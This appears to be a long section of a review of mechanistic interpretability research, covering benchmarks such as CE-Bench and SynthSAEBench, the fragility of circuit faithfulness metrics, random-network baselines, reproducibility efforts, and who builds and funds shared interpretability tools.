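AxBench and the automated interpretability test in SAEBench both use language models as judges, which cost money and can give different answers on different runs. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) designed *CE-Bench* to measure interpretability without a judge. They had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories about 1,000 subjects. For the subject "computer", one story describes an all-powerful machine and the other describes a device that can't add two numbers.

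The software runs both stories through the model and the SAE and averages each feature's activation over each story. If V₁ and V₂ are the two lists of averages, the benchmark computes

contrast = largest value of |V₁ − V₂|

independence = largest value of |V₁ + V₂ − the average of V₁ + V₂ over all pairs|

The first is high if some feature distinguishes the two stories, and the second is high if some feature responds unusually to their subject. The final score is the sum of the two minus 0.25 times a measure of how many features are active.

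Gulko and colleagues compared their scores with SAEBench's interpretability scores for 48 SAEs. The rank correlation was 0.71, and the two benchmarks ranked the same SAE higher in 77% of pairs. Part of this agreement comes from the penalty for active features, whose weight of 0.25 the researchers chose because it gave the best match with SAEBench. Without the penalty, the correlation was 0.55. They don't report testing the chosen weight on a separate set of SAEs.

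CE-Bench's contrast score also depends on a single feature for each pair of stories, so the other tens of thousands could be meaningless without lowering it. Gulko and colleagues left Matryoshka SAEs out of their comparison of designs because they had no SAEBench interpretability scores for them. They recommend using CE-Bench as a quick filter during development, followed by other tests, which seems the right use for it.

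### SynthSAEBench and features with known answers

Another way to deal with the missing list of concepts is to make up the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, created 16,384 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, the same size as GPT-2 Small's residual stream. Their software produces artificial activations by adding a few of these directions together:

x = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b

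Each d is a feature's direction, each c is that feature's strength (usually zero), and b is a constant. On average, 34 features are active at once. The activations don't come from a language model, and the researchers know exactly which features went into each one.

The data is meant to resemble what researchers believe about real models. Some features are common but most are rare, and some tend to occur together. About two-thirds of them belong to hierarchies, where a narrow feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if its parent, "dog", is active. There are far more features than dimensions, so their directions overlap slightly and interfere with one another.

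The researchers train an SAE on these activations without using the list of directions. They give it 4,096 features, fewer than the true number, because they expect real models to have more concepts than any SAE has features. They then pair each learned direction with a true one and average how closely the pairs line up. They also check whether each learned feature is active when the matching true feature is, and report the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1.

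Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores on both measures but poor reconstruction, as on SAEBench. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct answers reached 0.974, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to extract.

Matching pursuit SAEs, which pick their active features one at a time, reconstructed activations best but scored poorly at recovering the true features. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, which increased interference between them, reconstruction improved further while feature recovery got worse. The SAE was using accidental overlaps between feature directions to reconstruct the activations. On a real model, where the true features are unknown, a researcher would see only the better reconstruction and might mistake it for progress.

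Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a minimum test. SAEs assume that concepts are directions that add together, and the benchmark's synthetic data satisfies this assumption by design. The SAEs still made mistakes similar to those they make on real models. This weakens the argument, sometimes made in defence of SAEs, that they perform poorly on real models because the assumption fails there.

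The researchers also make a stronger claim, that an SAE design that fails on this benchmark has little hope of working on real models. This may not hold, because the synthetic data could be harder than a real model in some ways. Nobody knows how many features a real model has, how strongly they interfere or how deep their hierarchies go, so the researchers had to choose these settings. Matryoshka SAEs still recovered features best when they varied several of the settings, including the depth of the hierarchy, which makes it less likely that the result depends on one particular choice.

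Success on synthetic data is weaker evidence than failure. Some real concepts may not be single directions. Days of the week, for example, could lie around a circle, and SynthSAEBench includes no concepts with that kind of structure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also warn that real models may have properties nobody has thought to include. The agreement with SAEBench on Matryoshka SAEs is reassuring, but it covers only a few broad patterns, and the researchers already knew about some of them when they designed the data.

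Researchers can also use known answers to test a benchmark. Chanin, who helped build both SAEBench and SynthSAEBench, made synthetic versions of three SAEBench tests and ran them on 35 SAEs and on a perfect dictionary of the true features. Sparse probing scores mostly rose with SAE quality. TPP scores at the usual setting were almost unrelated to how well an SAE's directions matched the true ones, and the perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the trained SAEs on SCR. He recommends that researchers stop using TPP and SCR.

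Matryoshka SAEs had led on five SAEBench tests, and this removes two of those leads, including one of the two largest. Their leads on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing remain, as do their synthetic results. Chanin couldn't check automated interpretability or RAVEL in the same way because the synthetic features are random directions. They have no meaning for a language model to describe, as automated interpretability requires, and they don't come from a model whose answers could change, as RAVEL requires. Without such a model, SynthSAEBench also can't show whether a feature is useful for steering.

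## Whether benchmark scores and published findings hold up

On one of SAEBench's tests, Chanin's perfect dictionary scored below 11 trained SAEs. A benchmark can therefore rank wrong answers above the right one, and individual published findings can mislead in similar ways. Anyone who wants to build on a result needs to know:

- whether the same code gives the same result again
- whether the result survives reasonable changes in how researchers measure it
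- whether a high score means that they have found the mechanism the model uses

There is little systematic evidence on whether findings hold when a study is simply repeated. The organisers of BlackboxNLP, the workshop behind the MIB competition, write in their 2026 call for papers that such follow-up work is usually hard to publish. The examples so far are mixed. Murano's developers largely reproduced the earlier IOI findings, but when Arad and colleagues repeated AxBench's steering test, SAEs scored much higher than they had originally. Neither study seems to have been an exact rerun. Researchers know much more about what happens when they change the method.

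### How the choice of test changes a circuit's score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the faithfulness tests used in seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. A researcher must choose which units to work with (heads, neurons or whole layers), whether to replace a component's entire output or only what it sends to one later component, what to replace it with, and at which tokens to do so. The researcher must also choose whether to start from the original or the counterfactual input, and whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it.

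Their main case was the IOI circuit, which had scored 87% in the original test. For that test, Wang and colleagues had specified the token positions at which each head belonged to the circuit. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and changed the test:

- Replacing individual connections instead of whole outputs gave much higher scores.
- Using activations from another sentence instead of averages gave lower scores, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole outputs.
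- Ignoring the specified token positions also lowered the scores.
- Calculating the averages from a larger set of sentences raised them.

Some combinations scored above 100%, and others scored below 0%, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. Replacing connections at the specified positions gave a median score well over 100%. That result is awkward because this version of the test best matches how Wang and colleagues described their circuit, as a set of connections at particular positions.

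A circuit's score can even depend on whether researchers average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100% of the model's average logit difference. If the researcher calculates a percentage for each sentence first, the results are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first. Calculating percentages first gave substantially higher scores on their circuit.

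The average also hid large differences between sentences. The circuit did better when the repeated name came first in the sentence, and a few sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, which happens when the full model's own logit difference is close to zero. Because a circuit can look accurate on average while overshooting on some sentences and falling short on others, Miller and colleagues recommend checking the worst cases as well as the average.

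These results don't show that the IOI circuit is wrong. Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of replacement partly determines what the circuit has to do. They demonstrate this with Tracr models, which are tiny transformers compiled from a written program instead of trained, so the correct algorithm is known.

One Tracr model computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries each character's position to an attention head. If a researcher replaces the signal on this connection with the signal from another text, nothing changes, because the positions are the same in every text, so the connection seems unnecessary. But replacing the signal with zeros removes the position information, which makes the connection seem essential.

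In an earlier study, Conmy and others counted such connections as part of the correct circuit, but they tested search programs that replaced activations with ones from other texts. The programs scored lower for omitting these connections. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the three programs to work on connections and scored all three against the circuit that matched the programs' method of replacing activations. All three recovered that circuit perfectly.

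Both circuits are correct answers to different questions. For IOI, Miller and colleagues suggest using zeros if the circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and averages if the researcher takes that for granted. MIB fixes its counterfactuals, but the methods might rank differently under another reasonable choice.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

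In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis, which found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold, about one test in 20 comes out positive by chance.

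Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, looked for the same problem in neural networks. They gave BERT, an early Google language model, random parameters, so that it had learned nothing. They ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews and found several patterns in its activations that correlated with whether a review was positive, with p < 0.05. They acknowledge that a standard correction for multiple tests should remove these, but they also trained probes on the random model's activations that predicted sentiment better than chance.

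The remedy they propose is to compare the trained network with many random ones:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

Méloux and colleagues tested three kinds of probe, comparing a trained network with 100 random networks for each. If 4 of the 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 5/101, or just under 0.05.

Sentiment probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so a probe can probably learn that "awful" tends to appear in bad reviews even if the network is untrained.

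Only the middle layers beat the random networks on parts of speech, such as noun and verb. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes directly from the identity of the words.

The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia 160M's representations of their names. Here the researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and this fell to about 38% after the last random layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the end of the model. So the trained layers add some geographical structure, but a comparison with guessing would also attribute to them the structure already in the word vectors.

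Two of the three probes therefore passed the test in at least some layers, so the results give little reason to abandon probes. They do show that guessing is too weak a baseline. Méloux and colleagues tested only correlations and probes in their new experiments. They also write that SAEs, input attribution methods and circuit searches can produce plausible explanations of random networks, but they cite earlier studies for this, including their own work on circuits.

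They argue that random networks expose a symptom of a deeper problem, which is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence. Suppose a model computes an answer by two routes, A and B, and a circuit containing either one alone reproduces the answer. Asking for the smallest faithful circuit doesn't help, because both are the same size. Altering single components in the full model does help. Disabling A leaves the answer intact because B takes over, which shows that A isn't the whole mechanism. The backup heads on IOI create a similar problem in a real model.

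Méloux and colleagues want researchers to specify three things: the questions q that an explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer e gives)

A researcher might ask, for example, what the model would output if a certain attention head were switched off. Researchers should report how much error remains in the best explanation and how uncertain they are about it. If several explanations have the same amount of error, they should report all of them.

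The comparison with random networks requires little enough computation to become routine. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below 0.05, since 1/21 is 0.048, and some alternatives, such as shuffling the labels, don't need a new network. Reporting every explanation that fits is much harder, because a model with thousands of connections has too many possible circuits to check. Méloux and colleagues also call the random-network test a low bar. Passing it shows that training affected the score, but the explanation could still be wrong.

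### Faithfulness scores that favour worse circuits

When researchers replace the activations outside a circuit, they also change what the components inside it receive. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this context distortion. They suspected that some circuits get high faithfulness scores because they are robust to the altered inputs, even though they reproduce the model's behaviour less well.

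They used four tasks in trained language models, including IOI, and ten small models from InterpBench, whose designers built in the circuits. For each circuit, they calculated two scores on separate sets of 100 prompts:

- Faithfulness was based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the full model's.
- The behavioural score was usually the share of answers that matched the full model's, including its mistakes. For this score, they always filled in the rest of the model with activations from other prompts.

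They then compared pairs of circuits of the same size and counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the lower behavioural score had the better faithfulness score.

The first experiment used circuits made by swapping some components of a known circuit for others. When both scores used activations from other prompts, between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs were misranked on the four language-model tasks. Using zeros instead for the faithfulness score made misranking much more common. On a task where the model has to complete a year with a later one, 53.4% of pairs were misranked, which is worse than chance. In the misranked pairs, the circuit rated higher on faithfulness scored about 26 percentage points lower on behaviour.

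The second experiment used circuits found by four search methods, with 30 runs of each method per task. On the language-model tasks, with activations from other prompts, the results were as follows:

| Search method | Misranked pairs | Average loss in behavioural score |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC (tests connections one by one) | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
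| Edge-SP (learns which connections to keep) | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

The last column makes the percentages less alarming. Each circuit was run three times on each of 100 test prompts, so a loss of one point is about three answers out of 300. Some of the reversals are probably noise. The two scores also measure different things, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. A small change in probability can change the top answer when two options are nearly tied, while a larger change may not when one option is well ahead.

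The behavioural score isn't a neutral standard either, because computing it also requires replacing the rest of the model. The replacements are activations from other prompts, so the score should agree better with a faithfulness score that also uses such activations than with one that uses zeros. This may explain part of the increase in misranking with zeros.

To test their explanation, Geng and colleagues took 100 misranked pairs of circuits whose behavioural scores differed by at least half a point. They restored the original signals on some of the connections outside the circuits and checked whether the better circuit now ranked higher on faithfulness. For 96 of the pairs, they found a set of connections that corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts.

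They tried up to 50 sets per pair, and the largest sets covered 80% of the groups of connections they could restore, so finding one that worked was not very hard. The 60 cases in which restoring about 5% of the groups was enough are better evidence. It would also help to know how often the same search turns a correct ranking into a wrong one. The experiment supports the claim that context distortion contributes to misranking, but it doesn't establish how much of the misranking the distortion causes.

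Geng and colleagues say that their behavioural score doesn't identify mechanisms, and their InterpBench results illustrate this. In nine of the ten models, circuits found by EAP-IG matched the full model's answers more often on average than the built-in circuit of the same size, and in the tenth they tied at 100%. A researcher who picked the circuit with the best score would therefore usually not have picked the one the designers built. The EAP-IG circuits may well contain much of the real mechanism, though, because Geng and colleagues had to add many connections to the designers' circuits to make them run properly in their software.

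### What a trustworthy explanation should predict

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that explanations could serve some of the same purposes as ordinary benchmarks. Two models with the same score may use different mechanisms, one of which will fail on new inputs. An explanation could reveal this, but only if it is falsifiable, holds across repeated runs and new inputs, and predicts failures that nobody has observed yet.

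One example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and must choose a grammatical gender. If every doctor in the test data is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form could represent either "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the model is choosing gender by profession, which may be an undesirable bias. If it represents "male", it isn't evidence of that bias. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two, but a sentence about a female doctor could.

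Lee and colleagues think steering with SAE features often doesn't meet these standards. The same change can work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several features may affect the same behaviour with no clear way to identify the real cause. They cite a feature for refusing requests, found with an SAE trained on chat data, that didn't carry over to ordinary web text.

They argue this using examples from other people's work rather than a new experiment. Their third standard is the hardest to satisfy by accident, because researchers can often adjust an explanation to fit a known behaviour but not results they haven't seen.

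### The 2026 Reproducibility Challenge

BlackboxNLP's organisers responded to these concerns with a special track for papers of up to six pages that repeat established results and examine them more closely. They asked for random baselines, effect sizes, and tests on other datasets and models. The track includes a Reproducibility Challenge, whose description lists the dead-salmon paper among its motivations. BlackboxNLP invited participants to take a published paper and do one or more of the following:

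- strengthen the baselines, for example by tuning them more carefully
- remove parts of a method to find out which ones produce the reported gains
- try the method on other models and tasks, or with other tools, such as NNsight and NDIF
- add other measures of success, including tests of whether people find the method useful

The organisers explicitly welcomed negative results. This should help, because a researcher who shows that a method fails on a second model may otherwise have nowhere to publish the result. They also cited Arad and colleagues' work on SAE steering as an example of how a technique with disappointing results can work better with a more careful method.

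Submissions closed at the end of July 2026 and the BlackboxNLP workshop takes place in Budapest on 28 October, so it is too early to say how many findings held up. Even then, the submissions won't show the failure rate for the whole field, because participants choose which results to check and may prefer those they already doubt.

Reproducibility work is also gaining recognition elsewhere in machine learning. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the general Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge is now an official track at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. Accepted papers will be presented there in December alongside main-track papers.

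### Predicting whether a model will fail on an altered problem

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) judges methods by predictions about a model's behavior rather than by the circuit itself. AIMO, the AI Mathematical Olympiad, is a competition in which AI models solve difficult mathematics problems. Entrants in the interpretability challenge look at a model that has solved a problem and predict whether it would also solve altered versions.

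To create these versions, mathematicians turn each problem into a template. For example, one problem gives the three side lengths of a triangle and asks for the length of a line segment. In the template, the side lengths are variables, and a short program calculates the answer for any allowed values. The organisers can then generate as many versions as they need and run the model on them. If the model gets most of them wrong, they label its original success not robust. They leave out unclear cases, which makes the task somewhat easier than it would be in practice.

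The plan was to use 180 problems, half of them previously unpublished. Thirty of the 180 form a private test set, which gives about 240 test cases when run on at least eight models. A separate track for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters lets entrants use SAEs and transcoders, which would take a lot of compute to train for the larger models.

The organisers tested two simple methods on a sample of the data, using one model with 8 billion parameters:

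| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Probe on the activation at the last token of the problem | 58.37% (±7.5) |
| Classifier based on the model's confidence as it reasons | 69.23% (±10.13) |

The probe's range extends almost down to the level of guessing, and the two ranges overlap. Both figures are the best results among several types of classifier, so they are probably a little optimistic. Štefánik and colleagues conclude that the model's internals contain a useful signal. That is plausible for confidence, but the evidence for the probe is weak.

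The final test will be more precise, though not by as much as its size suggests. Its 240 cases aren't independent, because they come from only 30 problems and several models may fail on the same ones. Even if they were independent, an accuracy of 60% would have a margin of error of about 6 points, so small differences between the leading entries may mean little. The AIMO Interpretability Challenge website lists a submission deadline of 25 October 2026 and a workshop on 11 December, so there are no final results yet.

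InterpBench, by contrast, tests whether a method has recovered a known circuit, but only in small models made for the purpose. Nobody knows which circuit a model with billions of parameters uses for an olympiad problem. The AIMO challenge doesn't need a known circuit because its labels come from the model's answers to the altered problems. These labels don't depend on how a researcher replaces activations, so an entrant can't do well merely by matching the organisers' ablation method.

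However, an entrant can succeed without explaining how the model works. The rules allow token probabilities and other statistics that require no such knowledge, and the better of the two early methods uses confidence. A classifier might also learn that certain types of problem are fragile for every model. Such an entry could still help someone choose a reliable model, but it wouldn't show that researchers understand how the model reasons. An entry that used a circuit to predict failures and clearly beat the confidence method on the private problems would be much better evidence of that understanding.

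## Whether sharing saves work, and who gains influence from it

Researchers sometimes repeat an experiment only because nobody published the code or the trained components. This mostly wastes time and computing power, unlike deliberate replication, which tests the result. Shared tools should reduce the waste. They may also give the people who build them more influence over what others study, since researchers tend to use the models, methods and tests that are already available.

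### Eleven transcoders and four teams

The most specific claim that sharing saves work comes from Lin, who took part in the joint circuit-tracing project of August 2025. He wrote that the collaboration helped the organisations avoid duplicating work, and gave the example of a comparison in which four teams divided up eleven types of transcoder.

If each team had trained all eleven types alone, the teams would have made 44 efforts instead of 11, so the collaboration saved at most 33 efforts, or three-quarters of the work. The actual saving was probably far smaller. Lin says that covering so many types would have been burdensome for a single team, so a team working alone would presumably have tried only a few.

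Suppose each team had picked three types at random. The chance that all four teams would miss a particular type is (8/11)⁴, or about 0.28, so together they would have covered about

11 × (1 − 0.28) ≈ 8 types

That is 12 efforts, of which about four repeat another team's work, leaving about eight types covered. The collaboration covered all 11 types with 11 efforts, so on these assumptions it covered about three more types with one fewer effort. Real teams would probably have overlapped more, because all of them would have wanted to try Anthropic's original design.

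The types also differ in how much work they take. Lindsey and colleagues describe a few basic designs and several activation functions, the rules that determine which features are active. Some of the eleven types presumably share a design and differ only in their activation function, which is a small change to working code.

More generally, the work that sharing saves is roughly

saved = (n − 1) × c − s

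where n is the number of groups that would otherwise have built the same thing, c is the cost of building it, and s is the extra cost of preparing it for others and helping them use it. Lin writes that Anthropic's researchers spent significant time helping other organisations implement circuit tracing properly, so s wasn't small. Nobody has published the hours or the computing time, so there is no way to put a real number on the saving.

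For SAEs, c is large. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey of methods for labelling features and other model components, reports that academic groups are held back by the cost of training good SAEs and of paying for commercial models to label and evaluate their features. But a group that can't afford to train an SAE wouldn't have trained one, so it doesn't add to n. A published SAE saves that group no work but makes a new experiment possible, which may well be worth more than saved work.

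The four teams probably saved outsiders more work than they saved one another. A group planning to train transcoders can read in the joint post which variations didn't help and skip them. Researchers often leave such failures out of their papers, so others have to rediscover them.

Members of the collaboration still repeated some of each other's work. Anthropic's Fellows, EleutherAI and Goodfire each wrote software for attribution graphs. Some of this repetition was useful. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* concluded that its results on GPT-2 supported the method, but also hinted that different sparse models may break a computation down differently. If Goodfire's researchers had used circuit-tracer, any bug in it would have affected their results too.

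### What the usage figures measure

Tool developers usually point to usage as evidence that their work helps, but the available figures are hard to interpret. One NDIF page lists 32 papers that used its service, while the June 2026 copy of its home page gives more than 110. The counts may come from different dates or use different criteria. NDIF asks researchers to email it about their papers and has also written a program that looks for papers citing or using its tools.

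TransformerLens has a gallery of eight research papers that used the library, all apparently from around 2023. Neel Nanda co-wrote five of them. The list probably reflects which papers the developers knew about when they last updated it. It can't show how widely researchers use the library now.

Download counts can overstate how many people use a tool. The pepy.tech statistics page for *torchlens*, a package that extracts activations from PyTorch models, lists 94,989 total downloads, including those made by automated testing systems. The most popular version accounted for only 2.8% of downloads in the latest quarter. People usually install the newest version, so programs that copy every old version may account for much of the total.

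| Tool | Figure | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| NNsight and NDIF | 32 or more than 110 papers | how many needed NDIF's computers |
| NNsight | 891 stars and 84 forks on GitHub, April 2026 | how many people use it |
| TransformerLens | eight papers in its gallery | use since 2023 |
| Neuronpedia | over 7,000 attribution graphs by August 2025 | how many led to research |
| TorchLens | 94,989 downloads | how many were by people |

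A GitHub star is a bookmark, and a fork is a copy of the code that someone else can change. These figures all measure use, but the formula above requires the number of groups that would otherwise have built the tool. Few of the people who typed a prompt into Neuronpedia, for example, would have written their own circuit tracer.

A reproduction study helps show where sharing saves work. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated an earlier study of how language models handle statements that contradict facts they have learned. Both teams used TransformerLens, so the second team could load the original models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia 6.9B, through the same library and then add Llama 3.1 8B. The original code was public, but it was spread over several branches, and many scripts needed significant changes to work. The second team also rewrote the plotting code in another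 programming language.

The shared library therefore saved work on opening the models, but not on the code for the experiment. Murano's developers built its pipelines to share that code too, but they haven't measured how much time users save.

### How many separate libraries there are

Counting access libraries overstates how much work the field duplicates, because some of them use the same underlying code. In their August 2026 comparison, Bayat Makou and colleagues found five systems with a direct way to patch activations: Murano, nnterp, NNsight, TransformerLens and pyvene. Murano uses nnterp, which uses NNsight, so these five contain only three separate implementations.

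Developers have also removed some duplication. In version 2.0 of TransformerLens, its developers removed the code for working with SAEs and moved that functionality to SAELens, which Murano also uses.

Other duplication has grown. TransformerLens and NNsight began with different designs, so there was a good reason to have both. But TransformerLens 3 now puts standard names on Hugging Face's own code, as nnterp does for NNsight users, so TransformerLens and nnterp keep separate records of the names used for each architecture's parts. TransformerLens covers more than 50 architecture families and nnterp about 20, and both probably cover many of the popular ones. When Hugging Face changes the form of a layer's output, both projects have to check for problems. A shared list of names and tests could save them some of this work, even if they kept their different interfaces.

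New packages continue to appear. InterpLens, an interactive tool for examining circuits, works with both TransformerLens and ordinary PyTorch models. Its developers complain that researchers need hundreds of lines of custom code for every new model. Nanda had much the same frustration when he wrote TransformerLens in 2022. The complaint suggests that the existing libraries haven't eliminated the repeated work, though developers of a new tool have a reason to stress the problem it solves.

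### Who builds, pays for and maintains the tools

The main shared resources come from a mixture of companies, universities and small non-profit groups:

| Resource | Builders | Funders | Maintainers | Where it runs or is stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Neel Nanda, then other contributors | has sought donations through Manifund | Jonah Larson and contributors | GitHub |
| NNsight and NDIF | Northeastern University | US National Science Foundation | Northeastern team | GitHub; computers at the University of Illinois |
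| Neuronpedia | Johnny Lin | Open Philanthropy, Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic, Manifund | Decode Research | its own website |
| Gemma Scope 1 and 2 | Google DeepMind | Google | Google DeepMind | Hugging Face; Neuronpedia |
| circuit-tracer | Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski | Anthropic, through its Fellows programme | Hanna and contributors | GitHub; Neuronpedia |
| MIB | 23 researchers, mostly at universities | Google and an OpenAI grant programme, in part | its developers | Hugging Face |
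| Murano | Technical University of Darmstadt | German federal and state bodies | Darmstadt team | GitHub |

No organisation controls all of these, but Google and Anthropic each appear more than once. Influence is also concentrated in Neuronpedia, because it displays components from so many groups. In January 2026, Neuronpedia announced new collaborations with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and NDIF in a single post.

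The overlap between people is greater than the overlap between organisations. The public author lists and project pages show, for example:

| Person | Tools and trained components | Benchmarks | Reviews and events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda (Google DeepMind) | TransformerLens, Gemma Scope | SAEBench | *Open Problems*, joint circuits post |
| David Bau | NNsight, NDIF | MIB | *Open Problems* |
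| Yonatan Belinkov | – | MIB | BlackboxNLP shared task |
| Atticus Geiger | pyvene | MIB | *Open Problems* |
| Michael Hanna | circuit-tracer | MIB | joint circuits post |
| Callum McDougall | Gemma Scope 2, ARENA tutorials | SAEBench | joint circuits post |
| Can Rager | NNsight | SAEBench | – |

Five of the 23 people who wrote the MIB paper also co-wrote the NNsight and NDIF paper. A sixth, Sarah Wiegreffe, is on NDIF's external advisory board, whose 11 members are all from universities or academic computing centres.

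This overlap is useful because someone who has built an access library knows which experiments are practical, and someone who has trained SAEs knows how they fail. But it also means a few people's assumptions can affect the tools, the tests and the lists of important problems at once. Author lists can't show whether this happens, since they don't record who made which decision.

Figures on the size of the workforce are old. In a recruitment notice in *Circuits Updates* (April 2024), Anthropic's interpretability team estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability, with 17 of them, or about a third, on its own team. The estimate seems to leave out students, who do much of the academic work, and the share may be quite different now.

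### Influence over which models researchers study

Researchers can converge on one model without anybody telling them to. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviews research on what language models know about syntax. Google's BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results it covers, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. The review attributes BERT's popularity to its early availability, strong performance and suitability for many questions. The number of papers on the subject peaked in 2022, the year TransformerLens came out, so today's mechanistic tools can't explain most of this concentration.

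No similar count seems to exist for mechanistic interpretability as a whole. The survey by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues comes closest, but it compared the models' size and ability, which doesn't show how much of the research used any one company's models.

The models used in shared tools give some indication of who gains influence. MIB, SAEBench, AxBench and the first version of circuit-tracer all used the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Google DeepMind had published Gemma Scope, and AxBench and MIB tested its SAEs, while circuit-tracer used its transcoders. A researcher who picks Gemma 2 gets trained components, labels and earlier scores to compare with, and so has less work to do before starting than with an open model that lacks these. Having these resources available increases Gemma's use without Google having to persuade anyone to study it.

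Benchmarks can reinforce researchers' tendency to study the same models. Mueller and colleagues chose MIB's models partly for their prominence in the field, and they included GPT-2 Small, which was already one of the most studied. Including a well-studied model makes it easier to compare new results with old ones, but it also gives researchers another reason to use that model. Mueller and colleagues also included Qwen-2.5, which they say researchers hadn't yet studied extensively.

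Most of this work also focuses on English. Two-thirds of the studies in *The Grammar of Transformers* looked only at models of one language, nearly always English. The survey of feature descriptions reports a similar imbalance and says it is largely unknown whether the methods and concepts carry over to other languages. Tool builders could affect this, since feature labels based only on English text are less useful to anyone studying Hindi or Swahili.

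### Influence over which methods they try

Several studies have counted interpretability papers, but none seems to have counted how many use methods that began at a particular company. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) examines how interpretability affects language-processing research as a whole. It counted 477 papers in the interpretability track at two major conferences, about 7% of the total. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) used a language model to classify 2,009 papers by type of method. These categories can show that a type of method is becoming more common, but not who made it popular.

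Counting only mechanistic papers is harder. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) found that searching for "mechanistic interpretability" returned work unrelated to neural networks, and that adding "neural networks" to the search excluded relevant papers. Some researchers do this work without using the term, so people would have to go through the papers by hand to get an accurate count.

Circuit tracing is the clearest example of one company's influence. Within five months of Anthropic's paper, researchers at four other organisations had helped implement, test or host the method. Neuronpedia later added the version that OpenMOSS had extended to cover attention. Other groups had alternatives, including the simpler edge-scoring methods in MIB, but Anthropic's release came with software, trained components and help from its staff.

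Some of the ideas behind it came from outside Anthropic, though. The transcoder work by Dunefsky and colleagues supplied much of the core logic. In its April 2024 update, Anthropic also recommended *Sparse Feature Circuits*, in which Marks, Bau, Belinkov, Mueller and others traced circuits through SAE features in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. Academic groups and independent researchers can therefore influence a company's methods, and the company can influence theirs. The company may then have a greater effect on which methods spread, because it can pay people to build good software and train large dictionaries.

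Companies can also spread a method before anyone has tested it thoroughly. The same Anthropic update gives detailed settings for training SAEs, including the learning rate and the number of steps. These are useful to other groups, but Anthropic asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's preliminary findings at a lab meeting. Some readers will have copied the settings and forgotten the warning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later review of the field, uses different colours for formally published work and work that hasn't been peer reviewed, which seems a sensible precaution.

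Training programmes have a less visible effect. *Mechanistic?* (2024), an essay on the term and the communities that use it, describes MATS as a key entry point for people who come to interpretability from outside machine learning. Nanda supervises researchers there, and McDougall wrote the ARENA tutorials. Some newcomers will keep using the methods they learned first.

The essay also argues that an older community of interpretability researchers, who work on language processing, has increasingly adopted the word "mechanistic". Both communities have studied some of the same topics, such as how models change during training. If they don't read each other's papers, they may repeat each other's work even if they share a library.

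A leading laboratory has limited power to direct the field. More than a year after Google DeepMind's team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority, Alibaba published hundreds of new SAEs, and academic groups were still testing and improving SAEs. These researchers may have disagreed with the team, or they may already have invested too much in SAEs to stop.

### Influence over what counts as success

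Mueller and colleagues described a benchmark as a claim about what matters to a field. MIB, for example, gives credit for locating a known task or variable but not for discovering a new concept. The MIB team acknowledges that in many research projects, precise localisation is the key goal of only part of the work.

Benchmark developers can also affect the results because they are likely to choose tasks that suit the way they already think about the problem, and they know how to get the best from their own methods. Geiger helped to develop both MIB and DAS, the method that did best in MIB's variable track, though DAS would probably have led anyway because it trains on the variable it has to find. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1 alongside AxBench, where it steered better than the other methods that add a direction to the activations. Independent entries would help to check for developers'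 influence, but few teams have entered MIB's shared task so far.

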